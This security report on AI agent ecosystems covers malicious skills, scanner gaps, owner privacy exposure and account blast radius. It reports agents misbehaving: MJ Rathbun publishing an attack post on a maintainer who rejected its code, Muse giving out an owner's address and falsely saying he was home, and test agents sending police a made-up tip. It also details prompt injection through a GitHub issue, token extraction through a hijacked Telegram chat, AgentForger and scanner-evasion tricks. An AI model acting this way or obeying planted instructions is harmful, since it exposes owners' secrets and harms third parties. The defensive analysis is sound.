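Wiz did not report being able to change the heartbeat file through the database, so this was probably a separate weakness. It also lasted longer: in May, when ClawHub's scanner, ClawScan, reviewed a third party's skill for using Moltbook, the skill still instructed agents to fetch the file every 30 minutes. ClawHub's *Molt Skills* (2026) warns that the file was not part of the review and could change after installation. It recommends pinning the file, which means keeping a copy that someone has read and ignoring later versions.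 Pinning stops the site from sending new instructions through the file, though the agent will also miss harmless changes, such as a new rule about how often it may post.

### What changed when Meta bought Moltbook

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook. The best-documented changes concern legal responsibility. Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook* reports that the core service stayed the same, but new terms made owners "solely responsible" for anything their agents do or fail to do. The terms also required users to be at least 13 or have a parent's consent. Read literally, they would hold an owner responsible even if the agent was following instructions in Moltbook's own file.

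Meta was interested in the links between agents and people. In an internal message quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*, the Meta executive Vishal Shah described a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry could help Meta trace a hostile agent, but it would not limit the instructions the site can send to agents. Meta surely has better defences against break-ins than a three-day-old site written by AI, but the skill that ClawScan reviewed two months after the purchase still gave the site the same authority over agents. That skill came from a third party, so it does not establish what Moltbook's official sign-up file contains now.

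### The weather skill

An owner who installs a skill gives its publisher a similar kind of authority, because the agent follows the skill's instructions and runs its scripts. Attacking owners this way is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through something they get from a supplier. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes how O'Reilly had already demonstrated one in January through OpenClaw's skill marketplace, then called ClawdHub.

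One of the first real cases was a skill called rankaj, which claimed to be a weather tool. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) explains that its code opened the agent's settings file, which held its credentials, and sent the contents to an outside web address. The skill's program did the stealing, so there was no injection for the model to recognise. The anonymous site The AI Times reported on 30 January that Permiso's agent Rufio had scanned 286 skills and found only one credential stealer, a weather skill that did the same thing.

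### The ClawHavoc campaign

Within days, Koi, a security company that sells protection against such software, had checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. A typical attack went as follows:

1. Someone looked for a useful skill, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a tool for summarising YouTube videos. Another 29 skills had names close to that of ClawHub's own installation tool, to catch people who mistyped it.
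2. The skill's professional-looking documentation said that it needed another program to work.
3. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners could not open. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command from a web page.
4. The program stole data. The Mac version was Atomic Stealer, which criminals sell for $500–1,000 a month and which takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents.

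Two of the other malicious skills contained working code for searching a prediction market, with one hostile line around line 180. That line gave the attacker direct control of the computer, but only when someone ran a search. A reviewer who read the installation instructions and installed the skill would have seen nothing wrong.

The attackers needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). They also inflated download counts and ratings to push their skills above the real ones, which makes it hard to estimate the number of victims. Snyk (2026), another security company, found a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but the attacker returned with a nearly identical name later the same day.

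Removing a skill from the marketplace doesn't clean the computers that already have it. Some early skills set up a scheduled job that kept contacting the attacker's server even after the owner deleted the skill.

### Why the counts disagree

Koi raised its count to 824 on 16 February, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a higher figure from the security company Antiy. Other researchers found far fewer. Their papers include *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026), by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk; *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026); and *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), by Koc, Rivera and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA.

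| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Antiy, by 5 February | Not stated | At least 1,184 | Unknown |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, early 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, 2026 | 30,228 | 48 | 0.2% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

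The counts differ partly because they were made at different times, as ClawHub removed skills from the early campaigns and thousands of new ones arrived. The standard of proof also varied. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only cases they had confirmed by hand, and their *Technical Report* (2026) says they did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. The 206 in the last row are automated verdicts, mostly by GPT-5.5.

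Copies can inflate a count as well. Twelve accounts published all 1,184 skills in Antiy's count, and one of them published 677. The *Technical Report* also counts renamed copies separately.

Snyk added to the confusion with the headline of its blog post, *Snyk Finds Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads*. The figure of 1,467 is 36.8% of the 3,984 skills scanned, so it probably covers every skill with a flagged problem, not only the 76 confirmed cases. The most recent figure in the table is the most relevant for an owner choosing a skill today, but it includes only what ClawHub's automated review recognised as malicious.

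### What scanners catch

ClawHub responded to the February campaigns by adding automated checks. VirusTotal scans a skill's files with about 70 antivirus engines, and ClawScan uses a language model to assess the scan results along with information about the publisher. ClawHub also searches the code for dangerous patterns and uses NVIDIA's SkillSpector to examine a skill's instructions and requested access.

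These tools rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues found that 52.8% of skills had a flag from at least one of VirusTotal, the pattern search and SkillSpector, but only 0.69% had flags from all three. *Context Matters* (2026) found that only 33 of 27,111 skills on another registry had flags from all five scanners.

The tools disagree largely because they check for different things. Of the skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Of those it judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. Antivirus engines recognise known malware but can't determine whether a calendar skill needs to read the owner's passwords. SkillSpector may detect the unnecessary access but miss a malicious program bundled with the skill. For about a quarter of the malicious verdicts, none of the three scanners had flagged anything, and ClawScan relied on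 other information.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the scanners with human judgment. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and flagged any they thought a person should review. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills the reviewers would have flagged, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern search 22%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged about 24%. The test puts VirusTotal at a disadvantage, because many of the skills the reviewers flagged had questionable permissions or privacy practices but no malware. The sample also came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archived copy.

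ClawHub can't just block every skill a scanner flags, because malicious skills are rare and most of the flagged ones could be harmless. Suppose a scanner catches all 206 malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the other 67,247. It would raise about 3,360 false alarms, so about one flagged skill in 17 would be malicious. Someone would have to review the flagged skills or let them through.

Attackers have also learned to get past the scanners. *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes skills that got through between February and May. One had a hostile command at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding that made the file too large for many scanners to process. Two others, published on 17 May, used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc. ClawScan or VirusTotal should have detected such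 a well-known pattern, but ClawHub's automated audit passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other. ClawHub deleted all five skills that Unit 42 reported.

One of the five, a financial adviser skill, had little in its own files for a scanner to find. Every time someone used it, it downloaded a list of about 60 products with the publisher's referral links and told the agent to recommend them. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill. As with Moltbook's heartbeat file, a scan at publication could not inspect the list. To catch this kind of change, someone has to watch what the skill does after installation. Koc and colleagues think that the most accurate method is to test a skill while it runs in an isolated environment, but that doing this for a whole marketplace is expensive.

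### What a signature proves

A digital signature would let an owner check who published a skill and whether anyone has altered it since. The publisher signs the files with a private key, and a check with the matching public key fails if even one character has changed. ClawHub had no signature system when Koc and colleagues described its review process in June. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes signatures tied to an existing login, a public log of every publication and proof of which source code went into a package.

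With these in place, an intruder could not change a trusted skill undetected, even with the kind of write access to ClawHub's database that anyone had to Moltbook's. Look-alike names would be easier to spot, and if new identities took effort to obtain, a banned publisher would find it harder to return within hours. Signing could also protect a heartbeat file. If Moltbook signed the file with a key kept off its web server, and agents checked the signature, breaking into the server would not be enough to command the agents.

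None of this would stop a publisher from signing malware, or Moltbook's operator from signing a harmful order. Even an honest, well-known publisher can make a dangerous skill. For example, a known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku television devices that could also take commands through Telegram. The maintainer did not clearly disclose this or limit who could send the commands.

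*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) therefore criticises agent software that trusts any skill with a signature and the right clearance. It proposes treating every skill as untrusted code until someone has verified what it does. Until then, the agent would need a person's approval for each irreversible action, and afterwards only for actions outside the verified list. Owners would get many approval requests, since 78% of the skills Xiong and Zhang examined had no stars or comments to suggest that anyone had looked at them. The requests also may not show enough for an owner to judge the risk. With rankaj, an owner might have seen only a request to run a weather script, because the script could read the keys and send them away in a single run.

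## What does linking an agent to a social profile expose?

Moltbook owners claim their agents in public posts on X. This loosely identifies who is behind each agent, much as a signature would show who published a skill. Anyone an agent harms therefore has a person to complain to. But the claim also attaches a name to whatever the agent reveals about its owner. In a study of Moltbook's first week, about a third of the agents had revealed something about their owners.

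### How an owner claims an agent

An agent can register on Moltbook with a single request that needs no login, and it receives a key and a link for its owner. According to Exame in October 2026, the owner must then confirm an email address and publish a post on X with a verification code. The post follows a template in which the owner names and claims the agent. Readers can therefore trace the agent's Moltbook profile to the owner's X account, or the owner's X history to the agent.

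A completed claim proves that somebody controlled the email address, the X account and the claim link at one moment, but not that the X profile is honest. Luo and colleagues found at least one original post on each of 15,552 linked X accounts. On 4,802 of them (31%), every post they collected was a claim for an agent. People may have opened many of these accounts just to register an agent, although an account otherwise used only for replies and reposts would look the same in the data.

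The claim also can't show who writes later posts, because Moltbook accepts any post sent with the agent's key. Fortune (2026) reported a warning from Wiz's Gal Nagli that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one. Moltbook later introduced puzzles meant to be easy for software and hard for people, but Exame points out that a person can set up a program that solves the puzzle with a model and then publishes whatever the person wants.

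According to Moltbook, 214,000 of its 2.92 million registered agents (7.3%) were verified and linked to a person on 1 October. Among agents that had posted, the share was 84.9% in February, so an agent that reads Moltbook probably encounters a much higher share of linked accounts than 7.3%.

### What the link is for

The main purpose of linking an agent to a social profile is accountability. Financial Express reported that Moltbook's terms under Meta grant agents no legal eligibility, so only the owner can answer for a post. Meta wanted a registry of owners, and according to The Decoder, its executive Vishal Shah also saw the links as a way for agents to connect with one another on their owners' behalf.

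Linking should also slow mass registration, since each claim requires an email address and an X account. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of linked X accounts controlled exactly one agent. Yet Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, calculates an average of about 88 agents per person from Wiz's early figures. Most likely, people who registered agents in bulk never claimed most of them. The requirement therefore makes it harder to run a thousand claimed agents but doesn't limit unclaimed ones. A person can also open several X accounts, so one agent per account doesn't mean one per person.

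Neither purpose requires everyone to see the owner's name. Moltbook could keep the link private and act on complaints itself. A public link lets readers judge and contact an owner without Moltbook's help, but it also meant that an attacker could have collected thousands of owners' X accounts, along with their agents' posts, from Moltbook's public API on a single day, as Luo and colleagues did.

### Do agents take after their owners?

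Luo and colleagues studied whether each agent writes like its owner. They collected Moltbook posts from 27 January to 2 February and up to ten recent X posts by each linked owner, excluding the posts owners used to claim their agents. This gave them 10,659 agent-owner pairs. They measured 43 features of each agent's and owner's writing: six topics, seven measures of moral and political values, 12 of emotion and 18 of style, such as sentence length and use of "we".

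They then ranked the owners and the agents separately on each feature and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. After they corrected for the number of tests, 37 of the 43 features showed more agreement than chance would explain. For example, owners who wrote a lot about cryptocurrency tended to have agents that did too. But the strongest agreement, for the use of capital letters, was only 0.174, so the owners' ranks account for about 3% of the variation in the agents' ranks. An outsider probably couldn't identify an unlinked agent's owner from similarities this weak.

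Some agreement could arise because Moltbook attracted people interested in the same few subjects. To test this, the researchers shuffled the pairs 10,000 times, and the real pairs agreed more than the shuffled ones on all 37 features. Most of the resemblance remained among the half of the agents with no public bio. Pairs that were alike in one respect, such as emotion, tended to be alike in others, such as style.

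Luo and colleagues think agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use. However, they couldn't see the private files, such as SOUL.md, in which owners describe the personality they want, and a detailed file could also give an agent those habits.

People posting under their agents' names would also produce this agreement. The researchers therefore removed 942 accounts whose timing looked human, and in a broader test removed 2,142. Of the 37 features, 36 still showed significant agreement after the first test and 32 after the second. But half of the agents had posted no more than twice, which is too little to reveal a daily rhythm, so the tests are mainly useful for busy accounts.

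### What agents reveal

The researchers next had a language model, Claude Haiku, read the 44,588 posts by these agents and flag private information about their owners. They ignored any type of information that already appeared in the agent's public bio and counted only flags the model gave with high confidence. By this measure, 3,685 agents, or 34.6%, had disclosed private information.

| Subject | Share of all agents | Example |
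|---|---|---|
| Work | 27.3% | Developing Android apps |
| Location | 12.1% | Living in Toronto |
| Relationships | 6.1% | Complaints about a partner |
| Habits | 4.6% | The time of a daily morning report |
| Money | 4.0% | Seized bank accounts |
| Health | 1.0% | A severe long-term illness |

Most of the disclosures were about work, and many owners wouldn't mind strangers knowing that they develop apps. The headline figure is therefore less serious than it sounds, but 105 agents revealed something about their owner's health within a week.

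Luo and colleagues counted 6,220 disclosing posts, or 14% of the set, leaving out the model's less confident flags. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. They rejected 12% of the high-confidence flags, accepted 59% of the less confident ones, and found disclosures in 1.7% of the posts that the model had passed as harmless. Applied to the whole set, these rates imply about 8,000 disclosing posts, or 18%.

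It is harder to tell whether the owners wanted these disclosures. Luo and colleagues classed 47.4% of the disclosing posts as negative or mocking, and argue that owners probably wouldn't ask for such posts. But a post about an illness may read as negative even if the owner asked for it.

To find out whether agents that resemble their owners more also disclose more, the researchers combined all 43 features into one score for each pair:

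similarity = (h · a) / (|h| × |a|)

Here h and a are lists of 43 numbers showing how far the owner and the agent are from the average on each feature. The score is 1 if they differ from the average in the same directions and proportions, and −1 if they differ in exactly opposite ways. After adjustment for how much an agent had posted and other differences, an agent one standard deviation higher on this score was 1.32 percentage points more likely to have disclosed something, a rise from 34.6% to about 35.9%.

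The association was small but robust. It stayed positive in all 1,000 runs in which the researchers randomly changed disclosure labels to match the error rates they had measured. It barely changed when they removed the accounts that might be human. It rose to 3.40 points among owners with at least ten usable X posts, whose writing they could measure more precisely.

This evidence doesn't establish that resemblance causes disclosure, because an agent that has read more of its owner's files may both sound more like the owner and have more to reveal. The amount an agent posts is probably a better warning sign for its owner. Among agents with at least five posts, 47.9% had disclosed something.

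### From "my human" to a name

If an anonymous agent posts that its owner is unemployed and in constant pain, readers have little way to tell who the owner is. If the agent is linked to an X profile, they may be able to see the owner's name, photograph and employer. Luo and colleagues describe an owner who appeared on X as a professional developer and had posted there only twice, while the owner's agent wrote about chronic pain, mental health problems and unemployment. A recruiter who looked up the developer on X could have followed the link to the agent.

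Agents' posts about their owners may also be untrue, because models invent details. Luo and colleagues could not check the facts in these posts. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that one popular post was fake, though it seemed to show an agent publishing its owner's credit card details. False details can still harm the owner, as when an invented illness appears under their name.

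Hiding the link would not make every owner anonymous. The names of 6.8% of the agents referred to the owner's X handle. One agent, describing its owner's morning report, named the owner's own phone app, so anyone could look up the developer. Deleting a post may not help, because other people may have copied it. Zerhoudi and colleagues, for instance, have published their collection of Moltbook data.

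They also searched that collection for text that looked like personal data or credentials, and found 1,237 different email addresses and 806 different IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Machines responded at 321 of the IP addresses. An IP address can reveal a rough location and an internet provider. They could not tell from the search which of the addresses belonged to agents' owners.

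Credentials were much rarer. The researchers found 14 different strings that looked like private keys or like keys or tokens for services such as GitHub, Stripe and Amazon's cloud. None was valid when tested, but several were already days old by then, so some may have worked when the agents posted them. The researchers couldn't determine whether another 79 possible passwords, keys and tokens were real. Even if all 79 were, that would be few among 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Agents seem much more likely to reveal facts about their owners than working keys.

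The search also found 12,470 Ethereum addresses, 3,529 of which had a transaction history. Anyone can read that history, so an agent publicly linked to its owner exposes the owner's transactions if it posts their wallet address. But many of the cryptocurrency posts promoted tokens, so a large share of the addresses may be unrelated to the owners.

### Choosing and deceiving a target

An attacker who knows nothing about the owners has to send everyone the same bait. When agents are publicly linked to their owners' profiles, the attacker can first sort owners by employer, follower count or interest in cryptocurrency, then use the agents' posts to help word the bait. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose introduction on Moltbook indicated that it had access to its owner's calendar and smart-home controls. An attacker who read that would know what to ask for and could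 make the request fit the agent's usual work. The attackers in Gray Swan's competition did better than those who emailed Fiu partly because they knew the agent's task.

Attackers can also use what an agent writes to phish its owner. Moltbook's open database exposed private messages between agents, along with their owners' email addresses. Tran points out that these messages contain the familiar tone and shared details that make a phishing email convincing. Public posts contain some of the same material. If an agent has posted that its calendar connection keeps failing, its owner is more likely to believe an email that offers to repair the connection and asks for a password.

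An attacker can also deceive the agent by posing as its owner. Walsh's attack on his test agent depended on convincing it that his address belonged to its owner, and details from a public profile could make such a claim more believable. Kirk and Tran describe these risks but don't report a victim whom an attacker chose through the link, so we can't tell how often this happens.

### The keyboard sale

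An agent that writes from its owner's account can expose the owner without any attacker or research. According to Sataua, Matt Robb put Muse in charge of selling his keyboard as an experiment, and it gave out Robb's home address when the buyer asked for it. The buyer was outside the house within a day, and Muse told him that Robb was home when he wasn't. Robb and the buyer later made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

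Each step resembled part of an ordinary sale. Sellers give buyers an address, but normally after agreeing on a time when they can be there. Muse had the address and could send messages, and its approval settings evidently did not require it to ask Robb before sending this one. A burglar or stalker could have asked the same question and probably received the same answer, without using prompt injection. Because the message came from Robb's profile, the buyer also knew whose home it was.

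### Who wrote the post?

Like Robb's buyer, outsiders often can't tell who is writing from an account that an agent uses. It may be the owner, the agent, an agent under someone else's control, or an intruder with the key.

Exame found 651 comments on Moltbook with what looked like leftover instructions or drafts, such as a note that the user wanted a short and genuine comment. These are good evidence that a model wrote the text, but they don't show who wrote the instructions. Regular posting intervals suggest that software is doing the posting, but a person may have told it exactly what to publish.

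A dispute over a piece of code led to a much closer investigation. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected it because the project requires human involvement in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him, as Willison noted at the time. According to 404 Media, the agent used the post to accuse Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents weren't welcome.

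In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its post. Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It later withdrew the article.

Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent, so he looked for evidence in its activity on GitHub. He found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This makes it very likely that software was running the account, but the operator could still have sent an order during those hours.

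The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and denied ordering it or reading it before publication. The operator said they supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's SOUL.md described it as a god of scientific programming and included an instruction not to back down when it was right, but contained no elaborate trick to get around a model's safety training.

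Shambaugh also compared the operator's statement with the agent's posts. The statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, as if it came from a word processor, while the posts had straight apostrophes and many habits typical of AI prose. He put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without an order, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person posing as an agent had written it. To support the last possibility, he cited an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as agents produced 54% of activity on Moltbook.

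These odds are one person's judgment, and much of the evidence comes from an operator who has good reason to downplay their own role. The post's style is better evidence of who wrote it than of who wanted it written.

While looking for the operator, Shambaugh asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique code and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This test works much like a Moltbook claim. Both prove only that someone controls an account, so an intruder who had taken over the account could also pass.

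The operator had given MJ Rathbun its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine to protect the operator's personal data, and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. That was sensible for privacy, but it left Shambaugh with nobody to complain to. He has called for rules that would make agents identifiable and their owners traceable, and hold operators liable.

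If someone who lets an agent publish unsupervised could be responsible for whatever it posts, it matters less in a case like this one whether they ordered the post. Holding them responsible is harder to justify if an intruder wrote it. If Moltbook's terms under Meta had applied in January, when the database was open, a thief could have posted with an agent's key and the agent's owner could have been held responsible.

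To clear their name, the owner would need records of which computer had used the key, and Moltbook would hold most of those. If the agent had instead followed an instruction planted in a comment, the post would have come from the owner's own computer as usual, and the owner would have to find that instruction in the agent's logs, if the agent had kept them.

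## How much damage can one compromised agent do?

An attacker who takes control of an agent can do more than publish false posts in its owner's name. The agent's blast radius is everything the attacker can then read, change or do. It depends mostly on which credentials the agent holds, and it is easy to underestimate because access to one account often gives access to others.

### Drawing the accounts as a graph

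An owner can work out the blast radius on paper, using a method that security researchers developed for ordinary online accounts. *User Account Access Graphs* (2019) introduced diagrams of the connections between a person's accounts, devices and credentials. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I’m Surprised So Much Is Connected*, drew these diagrams with 20 people and found that they underestimated how important their most critical accounts and devices were. Adapted to an agent, the method has three steps:

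1. List every account the agent can use and what its credential permits there, such as reading, sending, buying or deleting.
2. List the ways into each of the owner's other accounts, including password resets and logins through another service. Some ways need only one thing, while others need two together.
3. Mark everything the agent can use. Then mark any account that has at least one way in for which every requirement is already marked, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark.

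Suppose a consultant gives an agent read access to her email, a token for posting on X and the use of a shopping account with a saved card. She also has online file storage, a newsletter that she logs into through X, and a bank account. The ways in are:

shop, X or file storage = its password **or** the mailbox
newsletter = the X login
bank = (its password **or** the mailbox) **and** a code from her phone

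An attacker who controls the agent starts with the mailbox, the right to post on X and the logged-in shopping account. Password reset links go to the mailbox, so the attacker can use them to get the full logins for the shop, X and the file storage. The X login then gives access to the newsletter. The attacker can't get into the bank account, because the mailbox meets only one of the bank's two requirements. The attacker can therefore reach five accounts, although the agent had only three, and can lock the consultant out of X, which the posting token alone would not have allowed.

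An attacker can take over an account through a password reset even if the compromised agent has only read access to the mailbox. The attacker can request the reset from their own computer, and the agent only has to find the link and post it on X. Short expiry times give some protection. An agent that checks mail every 30 minutes would always see a link that lasts an hour before it expired, but it would see a ten-minute code in time only about a third of the time.

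*The 2FA Illusion*, by Wang, Arora and Reiter, cites a 2018 study in which 89.1% of 239 busy websites let people reset a password with email alone. Because email can be used to reset other accounts' passwords, Rishi Bhargava, a co-founder of the identity security company Descope, put it first among the things people should hesitate to give an agent, in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*.

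### Without email, or with a second factor

The consultant could limit the damage a compromised agent can do by disconnecting it from her email. Or she could leave her email connected and set the shop, X and the file storage to require a code from an app on her phone for every login and password reset.

| Setup | What the attacker can do through the agent | Accounts the attacker can take over |
|---|---|---|
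| Email, X posting and shop | Read mail, post, order goods | Shop, X, file storage, newsletter |
| No email | Post, order goods | None |
| Email, with phone codes for logins and resets | Read mail, post, order goods | None |

Both changes stop the attacker from moving to other accounts, but only the first protects the mail itself. The first fails if the agent can reach the mailbox another way, such as through a browser in which the consultant's webmail is open.

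The second change works only if each website asks for the code during a reset as well as a login, and many do not. Wang and colleagues cite a test by Amft and others of 71 accounts at sites that offer a second factor, where 52.1% of the accounts could be recovered with access to the registered email address alone. If the consultant's three accounts were like those and independent of one another, the chance that none of them could be recovered this way would be 0.479³, or about 11%. Wang and colleagues also examined 50 major websites in 2024 and found some where two factors gave about the same protection as one.

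*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) scores how hard an account is to break into. A way in that requires several things together gets the score of the hardest one to obtain, and an account with several alternative ways in gets the score of the easiest. Requiring a long password and a phone code therefore doesn't raise an account's score if it also accepts an emailed link that is easier to obtain.

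The agent must also be unable to read the second factor. In Brave's attack on Comet, the one-time code arrived in a Gmail account the assistant could open. A code sent by text message is no better if the owner's messages also appear on the computer the agent runs on.

A compromised agent puts more at risk when it runs on its owner's computer. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warns that the blast radius includes the computer, the plugins and the agent's stored files, and that these are often close to a developer's credentials.

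Attackers can also change the diagram during an attack by adding or removing credentials. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends the method to cover this. For example, an attacker who has reset the consultant's X password could add their own recovery address. Disconnecting the agent would then be too late, because the attacker would no longer need it.

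### Which harms can be undone?

The number of accounts is a poor measure of damage by itself, because an owner can reverse some actions and not others.

| Harm | What the owner can reverse | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data read | Cancelling the token stops further reading | Every copy already made |
| Money spent | Many card payments, and orders that have not shipped | Cryptocurrency transfers and used gift cards |
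| Files deleted | Anything in a backup that the agent cannot reach | Work done since the last backup |
| Words published | The owner can delete or correct the post | Copies, and whatever readers did before the correction |

Read-only access lets an attacker copy private messages, which is the hardest harm to repair, even though such access has a reputation as the safe option. Most people's mail would do little damage if a stranger read it, but the owner can't tell which messages the attacker copied and has to assume that any passwords, medical letters and other people's secrets were among them.

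Whether deleted files can be recovered depends largely on where the backup is kept. If an agent can delete files from online storage and empty the recycle bin, an attacker who controls the agent can do both in one run, but a copy on an unplugged disk would survive.

An agent's messages can do harm even without an attacker. Tom's Guide reported that agents in an Anthropic test had sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic could tell the police that the tip was false only after they had received it.

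### The two uses of a public post

An attacker who can post publicly through a compromised agent can promote a scam, defame someone or make a false announcement, and these posts work better from an account that readers already trust. On 1 October 2025, attackers used phishing to get into the X account of BNB Chain, a cryptocurrency network, and posted about ten malicious links. According to Cryptopolitan's *BNB Chain confirms full reimbursement for victims of X account hack* (2025), the network's team regained control and later promised to repay everyone affected. No agent was involved, but a compromised agent with a posting token could publish the same links. The people who lost money were readers, so a diagram of the owner's accounts would not show them.

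A post can also carry private data out, and it then does not need to persuade anyone. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 with GitHub, where programmers keep some code repositories public and others private. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an owner who had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside tools. The connection covered all of the owner's repositories. The attack went as follows:

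1. The attacker opened an issue, which is a public bug report, on the owner's public repository, a simple Pac-Man game. Anyone with a GitHub account can do this. The issue contained instructions for an agent.
2. The owner asked the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent read the planted issue and then fetched information from the owner's private repositories.
4. It published what it had found in a pull request, a proposed change to the game's code that anyone could read.

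The pull request revealed the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary, and a plan to move to South America. Invariant Labs had set up the repositories for the test, so nobody lost real secrets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4, then a very recent model, and followed injections that the company called relatively simple.

Claude Desktop asks permission by default before each use of a tool, so an attentive owner could have stopped the leak. But Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. GitHub could not fix the problem by updating its own software, because the token permitted every step and GitHub had no way to know that text in a public issue had prompted the agent to open a private repository.

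Invariant Labs, which sells a product that enforces such rules, proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. The agent could still follow the instructions in the planted issue, but it would have nothing private to publish. The rule would be a nuisance for an owner whose work spans two repositories. A token that covers only the public repository would achieve the same result without the product, but the owner would need a second token for private work.

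If an agent can read mail and post on X, a similar rule would stop it from publishing anything in a session where it has opened the mailbox. The rule would also have prevented the consultant's agent from posting a reset link.

### From a Telegram account to an access token

The account from which an owner gives orders belongs in the diagram too. The identity security company Okta tested what an attacker could get after taking over the Telegram account through which an owner controlled an OpenClaw agent. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to the owner's computer, including Apple's Keychain, which stores passwords and tokens. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, describe how the testers, playing the attacker, got hold of a token in three steps:

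1. They asked the agent to retrieve a token but not to show it in Telegram, since that would be a security risk. The agent praised their caution and displayed the token in a window on the owner's computer instead.
2. They reset the agent, which erased its memory of having displayed the token.
3. They asked for a screenshot of the desktop and had the agent send it to the Telegram chat. The token was in the picture.

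The attackers gained a refresh token, a long-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. Whoever holds it can keep using the account without the agent until someone revokes the token. The attackers didn't need prompt injection because their requests came through the owner's channel. With this setup, anyone who has the owner's Telegram login can use the agent to get everything in the Keychain.

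Sometimes the agent resisted even less. In another test, it sent the refresh token for a Gmail account when asked, then warned that the token was now exposed and should be replaced. While filling in a form on a pie business's website, an agent running on a small model without safety training put all its stored passwords, keys and tokens in the box for an email address.

Models built on Claude often noticed the attack and became more cautious after repeated attempts. Jeremy Kirk told IT Brew that tricking an agent takes "long and slow" work (IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*). The reset helped the attacker because it erased the agent's suspicion along with its memory. Kirk and Daly do not give success rates, and their test began with a hijacked account and an agent that had access to everything. OpenClaw also had no single flaw to fix, because the agent is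 meant to obey the linked Telegram account.

### An agent the victim never made

An agent that the owner doesn't know exists can use permissions the owner once gave to an assistant. Zenity Labs showed this with AgentForger, an attack on OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which companies use to automate office work. Normally, an employee builds an agent by describing it to ChatGPT, chooses its tools and approvals, then tests and publishes it. *AgentForger Part 1* explains how one click on a link to ChatGPT's own site could do all of this. The link contained instructions, which ChatGPT ran without asking the employee.

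The victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have already connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack. Because the connection already existed, no new permission screen appeared. The instructions made ChatGPT build an agent with the victim's connected services, switch off approvals for Outlook, publish the agent and schedule it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent looked for emailed orders from the attacker, carried them out and sent back the results.

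Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* lists what the researchers obtained by email from their test organisation:

- a map of its people, projects, meetings and Slack channels
- the terms of a planned merger or acquisition, a board presentation about missed revenue and job cuts, and a list of employees with their pay
- a password that someone had pasted into Slack

The agent also sent colleagues a Teams message in the victim's name with a link to a fake login page. In other tests it prepared a request to approve a $242,500 wire transfer, and a calendar invitation that included the attacker.

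A diagram based only on logins and resets would miss the password in Slack. Messages and files often contain credentials for other accounts, so an owner has to check what each account stores as well as what it can reset. Zenity Labs argues that the main danger comes from combining sources. An intruder reading one mailbox by hand would need days to work out who approves payments, but the agent searched mail, chat and files together after a single instruction.

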